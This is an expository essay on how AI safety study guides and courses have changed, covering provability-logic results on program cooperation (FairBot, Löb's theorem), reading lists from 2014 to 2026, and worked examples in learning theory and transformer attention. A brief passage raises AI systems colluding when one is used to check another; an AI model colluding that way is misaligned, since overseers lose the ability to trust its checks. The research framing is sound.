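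Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving in PA that it is safe. It is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule but is better at finding proofs. The agent can't check the successor's actions in advance, because it doesn't know which ones the successor will choose. It needs a general guarantee that whenever PA proves an action *a* safe, *a* really is safe:

□Safe(*a*) → Safe(*a*), for every *a*

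By Löb's theorem, if PA proved this guarantee, it would also prove that every action is safe, including the harmful ones. So the agent can't have the guarantee, even for an exact copy of itself. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle.

FairBot needs a formula of the same form, but only for one statement. Its code makes that formula true, because FairBot cooperates with itself whenever there is a proof that it does. The agent can't get its guarantee in the same way, because proving that a bridge is safe doesn't make it safe.

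One way around the obstacle is for each agent to trust only agents that reason in a weaker system. *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* describes a series of programs in which AI(7) can trust AI(6), but not another AI(7). AI(6) can trust AI(5), and so on down to AI(0), which can't trust any successor. An AI that had to improve itself many times would eventually run out of weaker systems.

There are better partial solutions. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two ways to construct an endless series of agents, each of which can justify activating the next, without their deductive power ever falling below a chosen level. But in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that there was still no good way to do this for agents that reason with probabilities or have limited computing power. Any real AI would have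 limited computing power and would almost certainly have to deal with uncertainty.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes different logics that let agents avoid the obstacle. It leaves open whether agents using them would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where FairBot relies on Löb's theorem.

### Limited proof searches

A program that looked through every possible proof would never finish against DefectBot, because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Barasz and colleagues avoided this problem by treating FairBot as a formula, and said that versions of their results should hold for programs that search only up to a limit.

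Andrew Critch proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem for this purpose. His version of FairBot searches proofs of at most *k* symbols and defects unless one shows that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough, even though a proof of limited length cannot contain an endless chain of programs reasoning about each other.

Nobody has calculated how large *k* must be. Levine (2026) lists this as an open problem in *Math for AI safety*. He asks mathematicians to prove that one of the conditions of Critch's theorem holds for a specific proof system, and then to find the threshold using a "repaired" version of the cooperation argument. The word "repaired" suggests that the original argument had a gap. Duclaux and colleagues have since removed much of the doubt about the result itself. They chose a specific proof system and used Lean 4, a language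 in which a computer checks each step, to prove that two copies cooperate for every sufficiently large *k*.

FairBot is still impractical to run. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are about 10^130 strings of length 100, and a simple search would have to go through them all. Duclaux and colleagues prove what their programs would do without running the searches.

Limits on proof length also create new problems for logicians. A program may need to prove that another program's search failed, but a proof that no proof of *k* symbols exists may itself need more than *k* symbols. It is an open question whether it does, and some of the outcomes in the study depend on the answer.

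Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and Uncooperative Institution Designs*, wrote that even single games between such programs were still poorly understood, and listed ten open problems. Duclaux and colleagues solved one of them, the match between bounded FairBot and CupodBot, for their own proof system. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so two programs that mirror each other must choose opposite actions when they meet. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0. Duclaux and colleagues designed the definitions and theorem statements for the whole project, and AI agents wrote most of its roughly 159,000 lines of Lean.

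Simulation avoids most of this logic. Suppose a program cooperates outright one time in ten, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's move. Two such programs always cooperate with each other, and the chain of simulations stops after ten runs on average. Against DefectBot, the program mistakenly cooperates one time in ten, so it scores 0.9 on average, slightly less than FairBot's 1. Levine reports that proponents of simulation consider it more robust and easier to think about than the Löbian approach.

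### Access to source code

Barasz and colleagues called the perfectly reliable exchange of source code artificial, and claimed only that this sort of cooperation was possible in principle. Duclaux and colleagues studied programs with less information. Each program in their model is given the probability of facing each possible opponent, and cooperates if the total probability of the opponents it would cooperate with is high enough.

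They tried this with eight programs and a transparency scale from 0 (no information about the opponent) to 1 (its exact identity). In one version, programs required a probability of 80%. Every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and all the simulated populations reached it. Programs that required certainty cooperated fully only at a transparency of 1. The exact thresholds probably depend on which programs are in the set.

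Duclaux and colleagues are interested in these thresholds because cooperation between AI systems can be dangerous, for example if developers use one AI to check another and the two collude. The researchers also say that much work remains to connect their small programs to large neural networks, and they expect research on what happens inside those networks to help.

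## The guides of 2016 to 2019

Between 2016 and 2019 advisers moved logic down their lists, but most didn't remove it. Jan Leike put machine learning first in his August 2016 syllabus but still assigned twenty chapters of a logic textbook. MIRI added machine learning to its guide but left set theory and logic at the top. In 2019 one group was still publishing lessons in set theory, while MIRI was inviting engineers who knew nothing about its research to apply for jobs.

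### Machine learning first

Leike wrote the 2016 syllabus for undergraduates in mathematics and computer science who were planning their degrees, and for people in other fields who were thinking of moving into AI safety. He put ten subjects in this order:

| Subject | Main reading |
|---|---|
| Machine learning | Bishop, *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, or Murphy, *Machine Learning*; parts of two books on Bayesian statistics and information theory |
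| Statistics | Wasserman, *All of Statistics*, chapters 1–12; Durrett, *Probability*, chapters 1–6, for the more mathematical reader |
| Reinforcement learning | Sutton and Barto, *Reinforcement Learning*, chapters 1–6 and 8; Hutter, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, chapters 2–5 |
| Deep learning | Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, *Deep Learning*, chapters 1–12; Nielsen's easier book, chapters 1–6 |
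| Artificial intelligence | Russell and Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, chapters 1–17 |
| Game theory | Osborne, *An Introduction to Game Theory*, chapters 1–7, 14 and 15 |
| Philosophy | Background on superintelligent agents and the origins of the AI safety debate |
| Automata and complexity theory | Hopcroft and Ullman, chapters 1–10, or Sipser, chapters 1–5 and 7 |
| Formal logic | Boolos and Burgess, *Computability and Logic*, chapters 1–4, 8–20, 23, 25 and 27, or Enderton, chapters 0–3 |
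| Formal methods | Three textbooks on specifying and verifying hardware and software |

The last three subjects are listed as "more remotely related". Set theory and decision theory, both prominent in the 2014 guide, have no entries of their own.

Leike asked for a lot of logic, although it is low on this list. He assigned twenty chapters of Boolos and Burgess, more than from any other book for which he gave chapter numbers. The last of these chapters introduces provability logic, so a student who read all twenty could follow the argument about FairBot. The count is only a rough measure of how much logic he wanted people to know, because chapters vary in length and he accepted four chapters of Enderton as a substitute.

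The reinforcement learning entry is also partly theoretical. Marcus Hutter's book describes AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every program that could be producing its observations. A program of *n* bits gets a weight of 2^−*n*, so shorter programs count for more. Suppose only two programs fit everything the agent has seen, one 10 bits long and the other 13. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, a ratio of 8 to 1, so the agent gives the shorter program a probability of 8/9. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly, because that would require solving Turing's halting problem. Soares pointed MIRI's readers to the same book, though he thought one shorter paper was probably enough.

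Leike's advice on degrees leaned more toward mathematics than his order of subjects did. He suggested, for example, a bachelor's degree in mathematics followed by a master's in computer science, with a thesis on a theoretical topic. He advised students to choose harder classes over easier ones, and courses in mathematics and theoretical computer science over applied ones. He also recommended MIRIx workshops, which local groups ran on MIRI's research problems.

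Leike recommended specialising afterwards. He wrote that employers usually wanted researchers to have a PhD, and that it should be in machine learning, reinforcement learning, statistics or another part of AI. He advised students to become experts in that field first and turn to safety in the last year or two of the PhD. A student who followed all of this would spend several years on mathematics before training a network for a thesis.

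CHAI's bibliography followed about four months later. According to Bensinger's *MIRI December 2016 Newsletter* (2016), MIRI and other safety researchers helped compile it. The bibliography's first category, "Theoretical Background", covers probability theory, logic, theoretical computer science and game theory. But CHAI states that the categories are not in order of importance, so its priority ratings are better evidence of what the compilers valued.

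Only two entries under "Theoretical Background" have the top rating of 1, and both are machine learning courses by Andrew Ng. The first volume of René Cori and Daniel Lascar's logic textbook, which goes as far as the completeness theorems, has a 2, as do two texts on game theory and Judea Pearl's book on causality. The second volume, on computable functions and Gödel's incompleteness theorems, seems to have a lower rating, as do the textbooks by Boolos and Burgess, Enderton, and Sipser. In the next category, an introduction to AI and machine learning, six entries have a 1, including both halves of the deep learning textbook that Leike recommended and Sutton and Barto's book on reinforcement learning.

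The ratings also affected which entries readers saw by default. A commenter in the forum thread *Question* pointed out that readers had to change a setting at the top of the page to see the lower-priority ones. A newcomer who didn't change it would apparently have seen one logic textbook, but not the volume containing Gödel's theorems.

CHAI's compilers rated some research in logic more highly than the textbooks it depends on. They gave a 1 to *Logical Induction*, a 2016 MIRI paper that proposes a standard for good reasoning with limited computing power. They gave a 2 to Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem, although a reader would need something like the second volume of Cori and Lascar to understand why it matters. MIRI's research agenda on machine learning got a 1, and its other agenda, on agent foundations, got a 2.

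### How MIRI edited its guide

The machine learning agenda began in May 2016, when MIRI (2016) announced that half of its research team would spend most of their time on it for at least the next year. The team wanted to know what would follow if methods like present-day machine learning produced a general AI. In July, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced the full agenda and repeated the plan to divide time about equally between the new agenda and the old one.

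Soares's guide, which was meant to prepare people for MIRI's research, changed much less than the research did. In September 2016 MIRI added a note saying that the guide was built around agent foundations and that readers interested in MIRI's other agenda should read that agenda itself. About half of MIRI's research therefore had no section of its own in the guide.

In early 2019 a reader who was looking for work on corrigibility asked, in the same thread, whether MIRI had stopped updating its reading list. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied with the only major changes since mid-2015:

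- Pearl's book on probabilistic inference replaced Koller and Friedman's on graphical models.
- A free textbook on mathematics for computer science, by Eric Lehman and colleagues, replaced the previous one on discrete mathematics.
- MIRI added its machine learning agenda, Wasserman's *All of Statistics*, and *Understanding Machine Learning* by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David.
- It added Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria*, which is about how societies miss opportunities, and removed a collection of essays on global catastrophic risks.

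Bensinger acknowledged that the guide was missing a lot of new material. In 2018, most of its advice still dated from 2015.

None of these changes removed logic. Soares had already made the logic easier by replacing Chang and Keisler's model theory textbook with Enderton's introduction. In the comments on *MIRI research guide*, he called Chang and Keisler's book "unnecessarily brutal" for MIRI's purposes. The basics on MIRI's site still begin with set theory, then computability and logic, then probability, statistics, machine learning and artificial intelligence, though Soares tells readers they don't have to take the books in that order.

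The machine learning entry recommends Ng's online course for practical familiarity and *Understanding Machine Learning* for theory. The book suits the agenda well, because much of its research also involved proofs. One basic result in learning theory concerns how many examples a program needs. Suppose a program has 1,000 possible rules for recognising tanks in photographs, one of which is always right, and it picks any rule that fits all of its training photographs. A rule that is wrong more than 5% of the time has a chance of less than 0.95^*m* of fitting *m* random photographs. The chance that at least one such rule fits them all is therefore less than 1,000 × 0.95^*m*, which is just under 1% when *m* is 225. With 225 photographs, the program has at least a 99% chance of picking a rule that is wrong no more than 5% of the time.

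This guarantee covers only new photographs from the same source. The first problem on MIRI's list concerned photographs from other sources. In MIRI's example, every training picture of a tank was taken on a cloudy day and every picture without one on a sunny day. The rules "there is a tank" and "it is cloudy" then fit all the examples equally well, however many there are, but give different answers for a tank in sunshine. MIRI wanted a classifier that would detect this ambiguity and ask a person.

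CHAI's bibliography gives a rating of 2 to a partial solution, a 2008 paper by Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh. Their method keeps every rule that fits the examples and makes no prediction when those rules disagree. Each time a person supplies the right answer, the program discards at least one rule, so a program that starts with 1,000 rules needs a person's answer at most 999 times and never gives a wrong one. But this works only if one of the rules is right, and a large neural network can represent far too many rules to list. MIRI wrote that before anyone deployed real systems, somebody still had to find realistic limits on how many errors they would make and how often they would need a person's answer.

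Other problems on the list were further from existing theory. One was how to get a system to produce new examples of a concept without producing odd ones. A system trained on 100 burritos, with the goal of saving money, might produce tiny burritos, which still count as burritos. Another was how to train a system to write original stories when the person judging them can't easily tell whether they are plagiarised. A student would have needed to understand machine learning to work on either problem, but skill at training networks would have been of limited use. MIRI expected the new agenda to make it easier to collaborate with AI researchers, but still described the research as theoretical.

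### Practice for engineers

Bensinger added a notice to the top of the guide when he answered the reader's question in March 2019. In the notice, MIRI recommended that people with a background in computer science or software engineering apply for its workshops and engineering jobs, and said they didn't need "any prior familiarity with our research". For people who wanted to learn about the research itself, MIRI recommended the introduction *Embedded Agency* and Scott Garrabrant's exercises on fixed point theorems, with the old guide as further reading.

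In 2014 Soares had told readers that the shortest way to a research job at MIRI was probably to study the guide's material and then do well at a series of workshops. The notice gave engineers a separate route that didn't involve studying the textbooks, but it didn't say that researchers could skip them.

Catherine Olsson, an engineer at Google Brain, had already written *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), an 80,000 Hours guide for this kind of reader. She described two kinds of job, software engineer and research engineer. Software engineers on some safety teams needed no machine learning. They needed a technical degree or comparable experience, enough programming skill to pass an interview at Google, an interest in AI safety and, usually, a willingness to move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area. She listed MIRI among the employers for these jobs. Research engineers,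 who build and run machine learning experiments, had to meet the same requirements and know how to implement and debug learning algorithms. Olsson thought a strong programmer might learn this in a few months.

Olsson's plan began with an online course for a few hours a week, followed by at least 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work, implementing and debugging algorithms. Daniel Ziegler, whose case the guide describes, took about six weeks. Olsson told readers not to worry about novel research, and said that well-known algorithms were probably better practice than anything to do with safety. Readers could also ask the team they hoped to join for comments on their study plan.

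Debugging takes practice because a learning program can be wrong and still run. Q-learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, keeps an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step it updates the estimate:

Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α × [*r* + γ × max Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there. The step size is α, and γ makes later rewards count for less. When a game ends, there is no next situation, so the program should leave out the term with γ.

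Suppose a programmer mistakenly has the program treat the start of the next game as the situation that follows the end of the last one. In a game whose only move ends it with a reward of 1, the correct estimate is 1. With γ at 0.9, the faulty program instead settles on a value *V* that satisfies *V* = 1 + 0.9*V*, so *V* is 10. The program prints no error message, so the programmer will notice the mistake only by checking the estimate against a case where the right answer is known, and a complicated game may have no obvious case to check. A textbook that explains the formula gives little practice in finding this sort of mistake.

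Olsson told readers that they didn't need to "master an extensive reading list", but she did advise them to choose one area, read a few dozen of its main papers and rebuild some of the algorithms. She suggested deep reinforcement learning, defences against inputs designed to fool a network, proofs about how networks behave, and interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a network.

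The guide doesn't mention set theory, logic or computability. The closest match to Helm's list is an advertisement from Ought, a research organisation that wanted engineers who were excited about functional programming, compilers and program analysis. Five years earlier, Helm had hoped that functional languages would help people verify a self-modifying AI.

Leike's and Olsson's guides differ more than the two years between them would suggest, because they prepared people for different jobs. Leike advised future researchers, whom he expected to need a PhD, while Olsson advised engineers who could already program well and wanted to be useful within months. 80,000 Hours published both guides, and Olsson's does not imply that a researcher could learn the job in 200 hours. Some of the apparent decline of logic between 2016 and 2018 is therefore due to Olsson writing for engineers, for whom nobody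 had previously written a guide.

### New lessons in logic

Advisers seldom withdrew an old list when a new one came out. Victoria Krakovna, who had contributed to the 2016 syllabus, compiled the Future of Life Institute's *Introductory resources on AI safety research*. Its short list of collections includes both CHAI's bibliography and MIRI's publications, and its own selection includes both *Logical Induction* and a paper on training reinforcement learning systems with human feedback.

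RAISE, a group building an online course on AI safety, started publishing lessons in logic two years after Leike moved the subject down his list. Erik Istre and Trent Fowler had designed a prerequisites track in 2015 and then abandoned it. Toon, Veerle and colleagues announced in *Soon* (2018) that RAISE had taken it over, with at least 20 weeks of material. The first lesson, on basic logic, came out on 4 May. Each lesson referred students to textbook passages on subjects such as logic, set theory, probability and computability, and ended with exercises to check their understanding. The aim was to teach 80% of the relevant concepts in a bachelor's degree with 20% of the material.

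RAISE claimed that anyone who finished the track should be ready to understand most work in AI safety. A reader asked whether that included the work at OpenAI, DeepMind and CHAI, since the track had nothing on machine learning. One of its makers answered that they planned to add machine learning eventually. His own background was entirely in the foundations of mathematics, so MIRI's approach had been the natural place to start. He also thought experts had already produced much better material on safety-oriented machine learning, and he didn't intend to replace it.

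Other commenters were unsure how big a gap the course filled. One noted that there were many graduate programmes in machine learning but no equally clear academic route into agent foundations. Another thought that an undergraduate degree in mathematics might be enough background for agent foundations, and one in computer science enough for safety-oriented machine learning if the student concentrated on the right courses. A third doubted that a computer science degree would be enough, because a typical university offered undergraduates at most two machine learning courses. The second commenter also argued that the hard part of both fields was working out which questions to ask, and that no good material existed for teaching that.

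The makers' explanation is a reasonable account of why RAISE began with logic. In 2018, students could choose among several good deep learning courses, but they had to assemble the background for MIRI's papers from half a dozen textbooks. The explanation doesn't support the claim that the track prepared people for most of the field, though. A student who relied on that claim could have spent 20 weeks on the track and still been unable to read a paper from OpenAI.

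RAISE made slow progress. It soon went from publishing lessons weekly to every two weeks, and after about four months it stopped publishing new lessons so it could improve the existing ones. By February 2019, when it posted an update titled *AI Safety Prerequisites Course*, RAISE had revised seven levels. These still mostly covered set theory, computability and logic, and the group still planned to add machine learning. It also launched lessons on safety research itself. One series covered Paul Christiano's proposal for iterated distillation and amplification, in which a person works with copies of an AI on tasks too hard for either alone, and developers then train a new AI to imitate the whole team. RAISE also continued to publish textbook guides for the prerequisites track, and in July 2019 it posted a complete map of the track.

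RAISE later closed. In *RAISE post-mortem* (November 2021), toonalfrink compared it with a newer course from Cambridge that looked likely to succeed. He or she concluded that the main difference was the newer course's use of existing materials, which made it far easier to produce. That explanation seems to fit RAISE's lessons on safety research better than its logic track, which relied on other people's textbooks from the start.

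## What courses and programmes have required since 2021

RAISE tried to write its own lessons on the prerequisites for safety research. Later courses mostly expected students to learn machine learning elsewhere first, often from recorded university lectures. Logic remained as an optional topic and in a few programmes for mathematicians.

### Deep learning before safety, 2022 to 2024

In 2022 Richard Ngo compiled Alignment 201, a nine-week curriculum for people who wanted to follow current research discussions. The basic prerequisites were an introductory alignment curriculum and one course each in deep learning and reinforcement learning, or equivalent knowledge. But he thought most people who intended to work on alignment should get significantly more experience from their own machine learning projects before reading the whole curriculum.

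In weeks six and seven, readers chose one of three tracks: agent foundations, the science of deep learning, or eliciting latent knowledge, which is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. Agent foundations was therefore optional, though readers were supposed to know deep learning before they started the curriculum.

One commenter asked why the field paid so little attention to decades of research on human values, much as a reader of Helm's list had in 2013. Ngo replied that most researchers expected the hardest part to be getting an AI to reliably pursue any chosen goal. He thought advanced systems would understand human values very well, because models already infer so much from their training text. The commenter remained puzzled about how researchers could check a system's understanding of values without a sophisticated understanding of their own. ARENA and BlueDot Impact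 still don't list psychology among their requirements.

ML Safety Scholars, a 2022 summer programme, accepted people with no machine learning experience. It recommended preparation in probability, linear algebra and multivariable calculus, and told students that differentiation would matter more than integration. Most students then spent five of the eight weeks of lectures on standard machine learning material (two on an MIT machine learning course and three on deep learning, mainly from University of Michigan lectures) and the other three on safety.

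A year later the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, treated much of the same material as preparation for its own course, Intro to ML Safety. Dan Hendrycks designed and taught the course, which required a solid background in deep learning. People without one could take the first six weeks of the MIT course, then either thirteen of the Michigan lectures or eight weeks of a New York University course. Intro to ML Safety took eight weeks at 5 to 10 hours a week, so the preparation could easily take longer than the course.

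Reading groups asked for much less. AI Safety Fundamentals told applicants to its *AI Alignment Course* that programming and machine learning were not hard prerequisites. In autumn 2024 the Brown AI Safety Team, a student group at Brown University, offered eight weekly sessions, each with about an hour of reading and an hour of discussion. The group gave newcomers optional introductions to machine learning. An evening with these is probably enough to follow a discussion about reinforcement learning, but not to reproduce an experiment.

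### The programmes of 2025 and 2026

For its current round, ARENA looks for people who code well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability. Before the course starts, participants do about eight hours of reading and exercises on some linear algebra, PyTorch (a standard software library for building neural networks) and einops (a tool for rearranging large tables of numbers).

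ARENA's call for its seventh round, which closed in October 2025, listed the same requirements. The topics have changed faster than the prerequisites. For the eighth round, in May and June 2026, ARENA added a chapter on alignment science and new material on linear probes, simple classifiers that test whether a model's internal numbers encode a particular fact. It also added reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, for example by verifying the answer to a sum.

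ARENA has also changed how much time it spends on each subject. Its second round spent five days on the basics of neural networks, eight on transformers and interpretability, and seven on reinforcement learning. The current round spends a week on each of these, then a week on evaluating models and a week on a research project.

ARENA is probably harder to get into than its list of requirements suggests. Twelve of the 26 people who completed the eighth round had or were working towards a doctorate, and ARENA says it is not a true entry-level programme.

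Neel Nanda leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. His guide *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, updated in September 2025, assumes basic Python and introductory machine learning. Nanda tells readers to spend at most a month learning the rest of the basics and then start doing research. Helm, by contrast, had presumed that his list and its prerequisites came to more than a bachelor's degree.

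During that month, readers write a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, and learn a few techniques for studying its internals. One is activation patching, which copies internal numbers from one run of a model into another to see which of them change the answer. Readers then spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each before moving on to longer ones. Nanda also tells them to use language models to fill gaps in their knowledge. One exercise is to explain each technique to a model and ask for corrections, pretending that somebody else wrote the explanation to avoid flattering feedback.

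An earlier guide by Nanda and Smith begins with linear algebra. For programming, Nanda's *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites* recommends roughly the first third of a set of 100 exercises in NumPy, a Python library for arrays of numbers. Nanda also says readers should be able to fit a straight line to data in PyTorch, a much smaller task than writing a transformer.

BlueDot Impact's course requires only a rough idea of how developers train language models, which its two-hour primer covers. Each of the six units has two to three hours of reading and writing and a two-hour discussion. The follow-up course, *Technical AI Safety Project*, involves a project, but people who aren't comfortable coding can write an essay instead. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week student reading group, begins with a self-paced introduction to neural networks.

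Two other programmes are closer to the old lists. Yevgeny Liokumovich is teaching the Fields Institute's graduate course *Mathematics for AI Safety* in Toronto from September to December 2026. Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment, runs a full-time course called the Iliad Intensive. It chose applicants to the April, June and August 2026 rounds for their ability in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science.

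| Course or guide | Expected beforehand | Main topics | Length | Logic, computability or decision theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment 201, by Ngo (2022) | Introductory alignment curriculum; a course in deep learning and one in reinforcement learning | Supervision, misgeneralisation, interpretability | 9 weeks | Agent foundations, as one of three optional tracks |
| Intro to ML Safety, Center for AI Safety (2023) | Solid deep learning | Robustness, alignment, systemic safety | 8 weeks, 5–10 hours each | None |
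| Nanda's guide (2025) | Basic Python, introductory machine learning | Writing a transformer, interpretability techniques, small projects | Up to a month, then research | None |
| ARENA, ninth round (2026) | Python, linear algebra, calculus, probability | Neural networks, transformers, reinforcement learning, evaluations | 4–5 weeks, full-time | None |
| BlueDot Impact, *Technical AI Safety* | How language models are trained, in outline | Human feedback, interpretability, evaluations, oversight | 30 hours | None |
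| Fields Institute (2026) | No formal prerequisites | Deep learning theory, language model training, interpretability, game theory | 12 weeks, 3 hours of lectures each | Decision theory, open-source game theory, formal verification |
| Iliad Intensive (2026) | Strong mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science | Deep learning, learning theory, interpretability, reinforcement learning | 3–4 weeks, full-time | Agent foundations, AIXI, coherence |

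### An attention head by hand

Nanda and ARENA both have students build a version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers called a vector. Attention is the part of the network that moves information between tokens. A small example with invented numbers uses most of the mathematics that ARENA asks for.

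Take the tokens "Mary", "said" and "she", with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). One unit of attention, called a head, multiplies each vector by three tables of weights to get a query, a key and a value. Suppose the tables have these rows:

- Query table: (1, 1) and (1, 0)
- Key table: (1, 0) and (0, −1)
- Value table: (1, 2) and (3, 0)

To multiply a vector by a table, one multiplies the first row by the first number in the vector and the second row by the second number, then adds the results. The query for "she" is 1 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, 0) = (2, 1). Doing this for every token gives:

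| Token | Vector | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 2) |
| said | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | (3, 0) |
| she | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, −1) | (4, 2) |

The head then works out how much "she" should take from each token.

1. **Linear algebra.** Compare the query for "she" with each key by multiplying matching numbers and adding. For "Mary" this is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2. The score for "said" is −1, and for "she" itself it is 1.
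2. **Probability.** Divide each score by the square root of the head's size, here √2, which gives 1.414, −0.707 and 0.707. If the numbers in a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, a score that adds up *d* products has a standard deviation of √*d*. Dividing by √*d* brings it back to 1, however large the head is.
3. **Probability again.** Turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Raising *e* to the power of each score gives 4.113, 0.493 and 2.028, which add up to 6.634. Dividing by that total gives 0.620, 0.074 and 0.306. This operation is called softmax.
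4. **Linear algebra.** Add up the values in those proportions: 0.620 × (1, 2) + 0.074 × (3, 0) + 0.306 × (4, 2) = (2.07, 1.85).

So 62% of the weight goes to "Mary". A fourth table of weights converts the result back to the width of the original vectors, and the model adds it to the vector for "she". If that table leaves the result unchanged, the new vector is (1, 1) + (2.07, 1.85) = (3.07, 2.85).

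The other two tokens follow the same steps, except that GPT-2 lets a token use only itself and earlier tokens. Otherwise, during training, the model could use the word it is being trained to predict. "Mary" is the first token, so all its weight goes on itself and its result is its own value, (1, 2). The scores for "said" are 1 for "Mary" and 0 for itself, which give weights of 0.670 and 0.330 and a result of (1.66, 1.34).

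Training the model uses calculus. If training raises the scaled score for "Mary" by a tiny amount δ, the softmax weight *a* on "Mary" rises by about *a*(1 − *a*)δ. With *a* at 0.620, that is 0.236δ. The weight on "said" falls by 0.046δ and the weight on "she" by 0.190δ, so the total stays at 1. PyTorch computes these rates automatically, but the formula also shows why step 2 matters. If the scores are so far apart that *a* is 0.999, then *a*(1 − *a*) is only about 0.001, so changing the score barely changes the weight and the head learns very slowly.

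Most of the programming is doing all this at once for thousands of tokens and many heads. GPT-2 small uses vectors of 768 numbers and has 12 heads of size 64 in each layer. Since 12 × 64 is 768, programs often compute 768 query numbers per token and then split them into heads. A program that mistakenly splits them into 64 heads of size 12 can still run without an error. Nanda warns that people mostly go wrong in PyTorch when manipulating and multiplying such tables, and he recommends einops partly because it makes these operations easier to write correctly.

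Students can also count the weights in an attention layer:

- The query, key and value tables for one head each have 768 × 64 = 49,152 weights, or 147,456 altogether.
- The output table for one head has 64 × 768 = 49,152 weights.
- One head therefore has 196,608 weights, and 12 heads have 2,359,296.

The model also adds a constant to each query, key, value and output number, which adds 4 × 768 = 3,072 parameters, for a total of 2,362,368. GPT-2 small has 12 such layers, so attention accounts for about 28 million of its roughly 124 million parameters. Longer texts need more arithmetic but no extra weights. With 1,024 tokens, each head computes 1,024 × 1,025 / 2 = 524,800 scores.

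The same count helps to explain LoRA, a way to retrain a model by training far fewer weights, which ARENA teaches in its reinforcement learning week. The query tables for all 12 heads together form one table of 768 by 768, with 589,824 weights. LoRA leaves those weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, for example one of 768 by 8 and one of 8 by 768, which together have 12,288 weights, about 2% as many. The product is as large as the original table, but its rank is at most 8, meaning that all its rows are combinations of the same eight rows. Rank is a standard topic in a first linear algebra course, and a student who has forgotten it can run LoRA but will find it hard to explain which changes to the table LoRA can't make.

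Some later exercises need even less mathematics. One of Nanda's uses only school-level arithmetic, and most of the work is coding. Students write 32 happy and 32 sad prompts with the help of a language model, and record GPT-2's internal vectors on each. They average the vectors in each group and subtract the sad average from the happy one. If the happy average were (3, 1) and the sad one (1, 2), the difference would be (2, −1). Adding this difference to GPT-2's internal vectors while it writes should make its answers more cheerful, and students check this by having another model rate the answers.

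Evaluation work uses more probability. In ARENA's evaluation week, participants build a multiple-choice test for language models. On 100 questions with four options each, random guessing gets 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 4.3. A score of 30 is therefore weak evidence that a model does better than guessing.

Boaz Barak's course at Harvard emphasises measurement and scale. He writes in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) that researchers have repeatedly improved an objective once they could measure it. He adds that safety is often harder to measure, partly because it can involve worst-case behaviour. As in the shutdown example, even 1,000 clean tests can't rule out a rare failure.

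### The current advice from 80,000 Hours

The 80,000 Hours career review says that a newcomer will probably need programming, mathematics and deep learning. It recommends Python for programming. The mathematics consists of calculus, linear algebra and some statistics, and the review calls it "much less important than programming and basic, practical ML". In 2016, Leike had advised students to choose mathematics and theoretical computer science over applied courses.

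A student with a degree in mathematics, computer science or engineering has probably covered the mathematics already. For everyone else, the review suggests video introductions followed by recorded MIT courses in calculus, linear algebra and probability. It describes the exercises as more useful than the explanations, because people get good at mathematics by solving problems. The order matters a little because MIT's linear algebra course assumes multivariable calculus.

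For machine learning, the review lists an online textbook and several courses, and suggests learning PyTorch by building a first network. It then recommends studying one area of deep learning in more depth, particularly language models or reinforcement learning, and reproducing published papers. Because jobs differ so much, it advises readers to find out what a role requires before spending hundreds of hours studying.

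The review gives examples of what employers want from applicants, and they are skills rather than courses. Google DeepMind's safety team said it would probably want to interview someone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted to talk to anyone who could, within a few weeks, add a complex new feature to a major machine learning library or fix a very serious bug in it.

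It takes longer to become a research lead, who chooses the questions and manages a team. Most research leads have a PhD, though 80,000 Hours says that contributors can also work their way up. Getting into one of the top 20 PhD programmes in machine learning would probably require something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference.

Theoretical research requires less engineering than experimental research, and more knowledge of AI safety. The review's rough test of fit is whether someone could have got into a top-ten PhD programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science if they had prepared for it as an undergraduate. For a PhD, it suggests topics such as probability theory applied to AI, or the kind of computer science presented at conferences on learning theory and the foundations of computing.

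The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that was one of the few organisations hiring theorists without research experience in 2023, looked for four things:

- creativity, for example in proposing solutions to open problems
- experience of designing algorithms, proving theorems or formalising concepts
- broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science
- a lot of prior thought about the alignment problem

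A logic course would meet the second requirement well, but so would a course in algebra or algorithms. 80,000 Hours suggests starting research by spending 10 to 100 hours reading about one topic, then a similar amount of time trying to come up with new ideas about it.

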